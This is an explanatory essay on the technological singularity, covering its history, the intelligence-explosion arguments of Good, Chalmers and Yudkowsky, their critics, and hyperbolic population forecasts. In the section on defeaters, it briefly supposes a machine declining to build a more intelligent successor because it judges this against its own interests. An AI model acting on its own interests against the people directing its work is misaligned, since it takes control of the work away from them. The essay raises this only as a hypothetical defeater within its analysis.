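# The technological singularity: what the idea claims and how far it can be predicted

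## What "singularity" means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, moves beyond what humans can predict or control. In the best-known version, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine designs a better one, and so on, until no human understands the most capable minds on Earth. Versions of this story have circulated since the 1960s, for most of that time in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. Since 2025, the heads of some of the largest AI companies have used the word to describe the present.

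The word comes from mathematics. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry explains it as a point where a graphed equation heads towards infinity and stops giving physically useful results, as happens in theoretical models of the centre of a black hole. If a forecast contains a singularity in this sense, its model has broken down at that point, and nothing infinite need happen in the world.

### From von Neumann to the AI companies

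The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in print to describe technological progress in his obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Ulam does not date the conversation and paraphrases it in one sentence. That sentence does not mention intelligent machines, and it comes right after von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science.

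Von Neumann also had a theory of runaway machine-building, which he developed in his work on automata, but Ulam's sentence does not connect it to the singularity. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) discusses this work, in which von Neumann argued that complexity has a critical size. Machines below that size can only build simpler machines, while above it each machine can build one more complex than itself, and the process "can become explosive".

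I. J. Good, a British statistician, applied the idea of an explosion to intelligence. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined people first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and, for a little more, a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, which he defined in a note as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought the odds were against it.

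The better-known statement came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

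Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, named the idea. He recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints both the recollection and the *Omni* passage, in which he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

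Ten years later, in a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge gave the idea its standard form. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It listed four ways of reaching that point: superhuman computers, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge also quoted both predecessors. In his reading, von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

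Recent uses of the term are looser. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Elon Musk in February 2025 ("We are on the event horizon of the singularity") and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that June ("We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started"). In July 2026 Altman said that "we are now in the singularity", but added that the change was still part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. It is hard to say what observation would prove any of these statements wrong. Altman's smooth curve is also close to the opposite of Vinge's singularity, which was a break that made existing models useless. Klainerman takes the event horizon to stand for a system that can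 improve itself without human help, and he denies that anyone has built one.

### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about this confusion long before the companies added to it. Writing in 2007 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group he founded, he objected to people mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste" and sorted the ideas into three schools. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, represents the acceleration school, which holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so change keeps getting faster. Vinge represents the unpredictability school, which holds that nobody can foresee what minds smarter than ours will do. Good and Yudkowsky himself represent the runaway school, which holds that smarter minds will make still smarter minds in a self-reinforcing loop.

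The mild forms of these three ideas support one another, but each can be held without the others. Someone can accept acceleration, the idea that each generation of tools speeds up the making of the next, and still think that people will go on doing the inventing and that the trend will stay smooth enough to extrapolate. Kurzweil's forecasts depend on that smoothness. Yudkowsky points out that extending today's computing trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, to say what 2099 will be like, contradicts the strong forms of the other two ideas. One is that the future after that point can't be predicted, and the other is that faster minds will take over the work that produced the trend, so the old trend will no longer hold.

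Unpredictability on its own takes just one machine. Suppose that engineers, after decades of slow and slowing progress, build a single system far cleverer than any person, and that the system never manages to improve on its own design. The usual argument for unpredictability still applies to it in full: to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. (The argument is weaker than it looks. A spectator who cannot predict a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will win, and that may be the forecast that matters.)

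A runaway does not require a history of accelerating progress. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue that human-level AI may lead fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, without assuming Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, or any other exponential trend. Progress could even be slowing until machines take over the design work. A runaway could also be predictable in some respects. If it ended at physical limits, one might forecast where it would stop without being able to follow any of the steps.

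So evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another. For example, a chart of falling computer prices is relevant to the acceleration claim but, on its own, does very little to support the runaway claim.

Other writers classify the meanings differently. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separates a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The sense he regards as core lies between these and refers to the runaway process Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) makes finer distinctions, separating technology that speeds up the development of technology, intelligence that improves intelligence, and the mere emergence of superintelligence. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues,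 2012) reports a broader use of the term, covering "an event or phase" that radically changes human civilisation, a definition the Industrial Revolution would nearly meet.

### Strong AI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

In forecasting, strong AI generally means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and high-level machine intelligence mean roughly the same thing, but definitions vary. Chalmers sets his threshold at the intelligence of an average human and uses a separate label, AI+, for a system more intelligent than any human. Two forecasters who give different dates for "human-level AI" may therefore be predicting different events.

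In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to name a different thesis, that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things, and he argued that this thesis is false. His argument has little bearing on the singularity, because a machine that understood nothing could still design a better chip. Chalmers therefore proposes to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour. He notes that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

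Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual field. Chalmers suggests that it should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that merely ran very fast "weakly superhuman", and he doubted that speed alone would make a mind superhuman in the stronger sense. He asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years of a dog's life, would arrive at any human insight.

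Recursive self-improvement is supposed to lead from strong AI to superintelligence. AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. If this happens fast enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, a self-driven rise in AI capability that packs years of progress into months or less. Zhang and colleagues describe a causal chain in which recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, the intelligence explosion is the process and the singularity is the hypothesised end state.

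A system can improve itself without starting an intelligence explosion, and much present-day confusion comes from missing this. Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction between weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed framework and meets diminishing returns, and strong self-improvement, in which it gets better at improving. They class virtually all current systems as weak and find that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind. In one technique they cite, a language model criticises and revises its own answers, but the gains level off after a few rounds.

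Klainerman ranks named systems in a similar way. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, taught itself chess and Go within a fixed learning framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks, and some of those changes make it better at finding further ones. AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including some that its developers use to train the language model it runs on. These are real cases of AI improving AI systems, and the last two blur the line between the weak and strong forms of such improvement. Klainerman objects that people still direct the work and that none of it comes close to showing self-sustaining acceleration.

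### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the argument about the singularity depends on the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double. It grows hyperbolically if its growth rate rises with its size, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows two quantities that start at 1. One doubles every 10 years. The other takes 10 years to double the first time, 5 years the second, 2.5 the third, and so on.

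| Size reached | Year, if every doubling takes 10 years | Year, if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 32 | 50 | 19.375 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |
| infinite | never | 20 |

The right-hand column stops at year 20 because the sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never exceeds 20. A smooth curve through the column's points is the hyperbola x = 20/(20 − t), where t is the time in years, and it satisfies dx/dt = x²/20. The quantity grows by 5 per cent a year when its size is 1, by 10 per cent when its size is 2 and by 20 per cent when its size is 4, while the exponential grows by about 7 per cent a year (compounded continuously) at every size. The exponential is slightly ahead for the first ten years. At year 5, for example, it is at 1.41 and the hyperbola is at 1.33.

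The curve still reaches infinity at a finite date if the feedback is weaker than x², as long as x is raised to a power above 1. With a power of 1.1 and the same starting growth of 5 per cent a year, that date is 200 years away instead of 20. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews models ranging from conceptual sketches to detailed theories of economic growth, and reports that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in them. Predicting a date from such a curve therefore requires knowing the strength of the feedback quite precisely.

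A hyperbolic curve has a finite-time singularity, a date at which the quantity in the model becomes infinite. An exponential curve has no such date, because it grows by the same factor in every interval of equal length. When Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", he was using "exponential" as most people do, to mean "very fast".

Chalmers applies the halving pattern to AI in what he calls the speed explosion, an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of work, and that AIs come to do the work. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and the one after that three months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers says no real process would complete the series, because the known laws of physics set limits. Any model of this kind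 must therefore fail somewhat before the date it gives for the singularity. Chalmers still thinks speed and intelligence might reach the physical limits, which probably lie far beyond the human brain.

### Whether, when and how suddenly

The word "singularity" covers three questions that a forecaster has to answer separately. The first is whether a runaway can happen, which depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up the next by more than the rising difficulty of the work slows it down. Chalmers argues mainly about this question. He lets "before long" mean within centuries, and he makes the whole argument conditional on no disaster and no decision to stop. Someone could therefore accept every step of his argument without knowing which decade to expect a singularity in.

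Good and Vinge offered both a mechanism for a runaway and dates for when it might start. The timing depends on factors outside the mechanism, above all how long people take to build the AI that sets off the runaway. Critics should therefore say whether they dispute the mechanism or the dates.

The speed of an intelligence explosion would depend on how long each round of improvement takes and how much it adds. Chalmers conservatively allows decades for each step after human-level AI, though he thinks years would not be unreasonable. Vinge asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. Even people who expect a runaway disagree about its speed. Yudkowsky has argued for an abrupt jump, while Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, considers an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts a slow takeoff, in which people would see much of the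 change while it was under way.

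## The argument that machine intelligence could run away

The 1965 argument by Good for an intelligence explosion has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
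5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

The first three steps are hard to fault. Most of the dispute concerns step 4, which Good called unquestionable. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that many people have since questioned it.

Part of step 4 follows from the earlier steps, as Chalmers explains. If people built the first machine, and it can design a better machine than any that people can design, then it can design one better than itself. Its successor is an even better designer, so it can also design a machine better than itself, and so on. Each machine in the series is more intelligent than the last. But a series can rise at every step and still stay below a limit, as 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 … never reaches 2. Good's reasoning doesn't establish how large the steps are or how long each one takes.

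### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers's 2010 version of the argument has three premises that a critic can attack separately. The first is that there will be human-level AI before long. The second is that if there is human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human (his AI+) will follow soon after. The third is that if there is AI+, superintelligence will follow soon after that. Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters".

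Chalmers bases his case for human-level AI mainly on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. If the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to simulate it, they will be able to build something that behaves as intelligently as a person. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this second argument. Intelligence may have evolved only a handful of times in the universe, and any creature that asks how likely this was must live on a planet where it happened, so our own existence doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in his 2012 reply to critics because of this objection.

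Whether human-level AI leads to more intelligent AI depends on how people build it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since people have no clear way to make it produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original brain. A learning algorithm probably is extendible, since its makers can improve the algorithm or let it learn for longer.

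Chalmers's move from AI+ to superintelligence repeats Good's step 4, but adds the assumption that Good left out. He supposes that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and calls this the proportionality thesis. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker could then design a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than any its maker could design. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

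Whether the thesis holds depends partly on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He also shows that the argument can work without a general notion of intelligence, as long as there is one ability that helps to create more of itself (he suggests programming) and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. If scientific reasoning improves along with programming skill, an explosion in programming will bring an explosion in science. Chalmers treats the strength of such links as an open question, but he finds the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

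Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops people or machines from using their existing ability to create intelligent systems. It might be an outside circumstance, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or it might be a lack of will. Governments could ban the work, or a machine could conclude that building a more intelligent successor was against its own interests. Chalmers thinks motives are more likely than anything else to prevent a runaway. When he raised the possibility of a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the US government would not attempt one, because a ban would only make a foreign power more likely to develop the technology first.

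The qualification about defeaters does not cover shrinking gains in intelligence, because if gains shrank from one generation to the next, the machines would lack the ability in question. A critic can therefore refute Chalmers's conclusion by showing that the proportionality thesis is false, without pointing to any war, ban or disaster.

### What happens when the gains shrink

Suppose the first machine scores 100 on an agreed scale of design ability. In the middle column of the table, each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent. In the right-hand column, the first gain is also 10 per cent, but each later gain is half the one before, a case that Chalmers raises.

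| Generation | Score if every gain is 10 per cent | Score if each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 20 | 672.7 | 121.4 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

With steady gains, the machines pass a hundred times the starting level in the 49th generation. With halving gains, they never get past about 121.4. Yet every machine in the right-hand column is better than the one that made it, so machines can keep designing better machines without an explosion.

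The outcome depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink. If successive gains were 10 per cent, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on (10 per cent divided by the generation number), the score would have no ceiling but would take about 620 generations to double. A ceiling can also be high. If the first gain is 100 per cent and each later one is half the last, the score levels off at nearly five times its starting value. Critics who say that returns diminish and defenders who say that each machine can improve on itself therefore both need to show how quickly the gains would shrink.

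Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He says Alan Turing was only a little better at designing than an average person, but that this difference was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing important. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything themselves, which is the ability the proportionality thesis concerns. At most, Turing's case shows that talent brought a large return once, but the argument requires large returns to continue.

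The AI researcher Drew McDermott had already argued that a series of ever smaller gains in intelligence reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because a machine counts as the next generation only if it exceeds its maker's intelligence by a fixed minimum. That is correct, but the argument then has to show that there will always be a next generation. Chalmers conceded that he had no conclusive argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had concentrated on proportionality.

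Chalmers also passed on a parody of the argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a "superteacher" teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so superteachers should produce still better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suspects that this fails because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and because pupils' brains set a limit. Designing AI may well be different, but someone has to show that it is.

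Chalmers has a fallback argument that does not assume proportionality. Even if machines could not become much more intelligent than people, they could run faster and in greater numbers. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and suggests that it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

### Yudkowsky's reactor and Hanson's toolmakers

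Yudkowsky treats this as a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking. He calls the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and compares it with k, a number physicists use for nuclear reactors. k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the reactor down.

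If the equivalent of k for AI is below 1, Yudkowsky calls the result an intelligence fizzle. An AI that invests an amount of thought w in itself might get back only log(w), and reinvesting that would give log(w + log(w)). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

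Yudkowsky's case for a k far above 1 starts from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence apparently did not require exponentially more natural selection. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves faster neurons or bigger brains, whereas an AI could make comparable improvements to itself. Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It is also indirect, because the improvements that are hard to produce by natural selection may be quite different from those that are hard for software engineers.

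Hanson had raised his objections before this paper, in blog posts he and Yudkowsky wrote in late 2008, which are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local" rise in capability, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him explaining that "fast" meant weeks or hours. Hanson mainly disputed that the rise would be local. He imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools in private until it can take over most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

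Hanson then described the closest real case he knew. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his team spent years building them. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. They were right about the technology and years ahead of everyone else, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

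Yudkowsky answered that the important variable is how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A better mouse made the team's work easier but did not make its members smarter. The Engelbart case therefore shows that a weak feedback loop can fail, but it leaves open what a strong one would do. Hanson's point about small insights still holds, however, because a single AI project would have to produce for itself what thousands of people elsewhere now contribute.

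In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) later listed three rare things: very lumpy technical advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A reader replied that the first two probably go together, because a system able to improve itself would advance quickly. If so, one can't simply multiply three small probabilities to get the chance of all three. Even if Hanson is right, a runaway could happen across the whole economy. In his own model of an economy run by emulated human brains, output doubles within months.

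### Thorstad's objections and the best replies

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he denies that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He argues that this claim is extraordinary, so its defenders need correspondingly strong evidence and can't just show that such growth is physically possible. The demand is fair, but some versions of the claim need more evidence than others. In a model that Thorstad takes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, whereas Chalmers claims only that superintelligence will arrive within centuries if nothing prevents it.

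Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. Chip research became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and he thinks AIs doing research would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them. The best reply is that chips kept improving anyway, because companies put far more people and money into the work. In a runaway, AI progress would itself supply the extra researchers. Suppose that each round of improvement doubles the AI workforce. If the next round needs 1.5 times as much work, it takes 25% less time. If it needs three times as much, it takes 50% longer. Harder ideas therefore slow a runaway, but whether they stop it depends on how fast the required work grows relative to the workforce, which this objection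 doesn't establish.

The same evidence is a bigger problem for Bostrom's argument. His case for very fast growth assumes that intelligence becomes easier to improve as it rises. He supports this by pointing to the regular doubling of computing power under roughly constant effort, but Thorstad notes that the effort was far from constant.

Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If one hour of a ten-hour job can't be shortened, the whole job can't be sped up more than tenfold, however fast the rest becomes. Thorstad expects mining, factory building and power generation to hold AI back in this way. But a tenfold speed-up would fit two years of progress into less than three months, which is enough for an intelligence explosion as defined earlier, at least for as long as it lasted. Yudkowsky adds that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, will look for ways around whatever is slowing it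 down.

Some delays may be unavoidable. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but each test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster. Luuk built the fixed testing time into the model, so the simulation illustrates the bottleneck more than it proves that one exists. He also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work. Much AI research is digital, although a large training run is a slow test.

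Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. Chips overheat, new factories cost billions, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers replies that evolution is unlikely to have stopped anywhere near the highest possible intelligence, so intelligence far above ours should be possible. This is a good answer to the claim that physics forbids superintelligence, but a poor one to the claim that the need for energy and factories will slow progress toward it. Chalmers says there is enough energy for many generations of AI+, but gives no calculation.

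Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. He cites Thompson and colleagues' survey of computing power and performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

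Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, as Chalmers warned. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 to about a hundred to one, so a steady climb in rating is an exponential climb in the odds of winning. This doesn't support the proportionality thesis, because the odds of winning at chess are no better a measure of design ability than ratings are. A runaway depends on how much faster a better system does AI research, which none of the five tasks measures.

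### Why the argument gives no date or speed

This kind of reasoning can show that AI far beyond human level will follow if some ability helps to create more of itself, the gains do not shrink too quickly, and nothing stops people or machines from using that ability. None of the objections above shows that these conditions are impossible to meet, and Thorstad does not claim that they are. A post on Econlib (2013), an economics site, dismissed such reasoning because "observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination". The post rejects the conditional claim too quickly, but it is right about the sizes of the gains, which nobody can work out from definitions.

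Even if we knew how much each generation of machines improved on the last, the speed of growth would also depend on how long a generation takes. At 10 per cent a generation, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations, which is about four years if each lasts a month and 490 years if each lasts a decade. Fermi's reactor shows how much this timing can matter. Its output doubled every two minutes only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same neutron multiplication factor, k, and no delay, Yudkowsky notes, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Fermi could control the reaction because he understood neutrons well, and Yudkowsky says that nobody understands thinking machines to that degree.

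The date of a runaway is even harder to predict, because the starting point is uncertain too. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He based this on his impression that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, not on his three premises. Yudkowsky is much more confident of a runaway, but he lists its date among the things people would like to know and probably can't.

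## Dates read off long-run growth curves

Arguments about the mechanism of a runaway don't yield a date, so some writers have tried to derive one from historical data. They plot population, economic output or computing power over a long period, fit a curve and extend it. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in a definite year. The best-known forecast of this kind was for 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

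### The population curve of 1960

In *Doomsday* (*Science*, 1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population for dates from the time of Christ to the 1950s.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate. They form coalitions and share techniques until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then improve living conditions for each person, and so grow faster.

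They called the birth rate minus the death rate the population's "productivity" and assumed that it rises with the number of people, N, as a₀N^(1/k). The population then grows at the rate dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k). The value of k had to come from the data, and the best fit was 0.990, give or take 0.009. Productivity had therefore been almost exactly proportional to population. Solving the equation gives the number of people in year t:

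N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula typically missed the historical population estimates by about 7 per cent. In the formula, each doubling of the population takes about half of the time left before 2026.87, when the population becomes infinite.

The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, but the date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The forecast was also conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. The article ended by proposing to prevent the outcome with a "peoplo-stat", some social mechanism that would hold families to slightly more than two children.

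The table compares the formula's values for the start of each year with the actual figures, which are rounded. The actual figure for 2023 is Yakovenko's.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |

The formula's estimate of world population was slightly too low for the year of publication, about an eighth too high for 2000, and more than three times the actual figure for 2020. For the day before doomsday, it gives about 60 trillion people, or more than a million per square mile of land.

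The population count is stronger evidence against the formula than the passing of the date, because the date has a margin of error. Even with doomsday moved to 2032, the latest year within that margin, and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives more than 19 billion people for 2023.

### Why the population left the curve

The fitted constants imply that population should grow by about 1.6 per cent a year when there are 3 billion people and by about 4.3 per cent when there are 8 billion. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Women in most of the world were having fewer children even as living standards rose. Von Foerster and colleagues may well have been right that more people produce more useful knowledge, but their forecast failed because better living conditions stopped leading to faster population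 growth.

Writers disagree about when the curve stopped fitting. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the divergence to the 1960s, only a few years after the article appeared, while Yakovenko places it after 2000. They differ partly because they use different measures. The growth rate turned down in the late 1960s, but the total stayed near the curve for another three decades, so the total alone would not have revealed the failure until then.

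Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1 divided by the population, which turns a simple hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero when the population becomes infinite. The data follow such a line from about 1700 to 2000. If extended, the line reaches zero in 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960, but the points after 2000 bend away from it.

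Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve. That curve also goes to infinity, but not until 3130, and it would have led to only about 0.8 billion people today. Around 1693 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the heavy use of fossil fuels.

Von Foerster and colleagues wrote in their 1960 article that Charlemagne, using their equation and the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Yakovenko's figures undermine this claim, because a forecaster who fitted the data up to 1700 would have missed the article's doomsday date by eleven centuries. Even if the forecasts had converged as claimed, they would have converged on a date that was itself only a forecast.

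The date is also hard to determine within the period when the hyperbola fits. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried singularity years of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population data up to 2000, and Yakovenko reports that all three gave decent fits, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A small change in the assumed strength of the feedback therefore moved the date by twenty years. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette combined population with economic data and estimated 2052, plus or minus ten years. They interpreted this date as a transition to some new kind of behaviour, not a literal infinity.

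Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak, using a formula from quantum physics in which two lines that seem bound to cross bend away from each other. The formula gives a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. This forecast also looks fragile, because growth would have to average only 0.3 per cent a year between 2023, when the population was 8.06 billion, and 2030. Growth was about 1 per cent a year around 2020, and the formula contains no birth rates or ages that would give a reason to expect such a sudden drop.

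### From population to world output

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a better theoretical basis, building on a model by the demographer Ronald Lee and using population estimates that went back a million years. In this account, a larger population has more ideas, and one person's idea can help everyone. In poor farming societies, better techniques mostly feed more people instead of making each person richer, and the larger population then has still more ideas. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), Kremer found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population size, and his equations produced hyperbolic growth in both population and productivity.

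Once richer families choose to have fewer children, extra output no longer leads to extra people. But it can still pay for machines, education and research, so total output might keep accelerating after population has stopped doing so. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tested this idea on estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

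Roodman's series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure multiplies an estimated 4 million people by $400 each, the assumed cost of bare subsistence. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so for most of history the output series is largely the population series in different units. Roodman's curve therefore doesn't independently confirm the 1960 one. The early numbers are also partly guesswork, and Roodman quotes a joking admission of this from one widely used set of population estimates.

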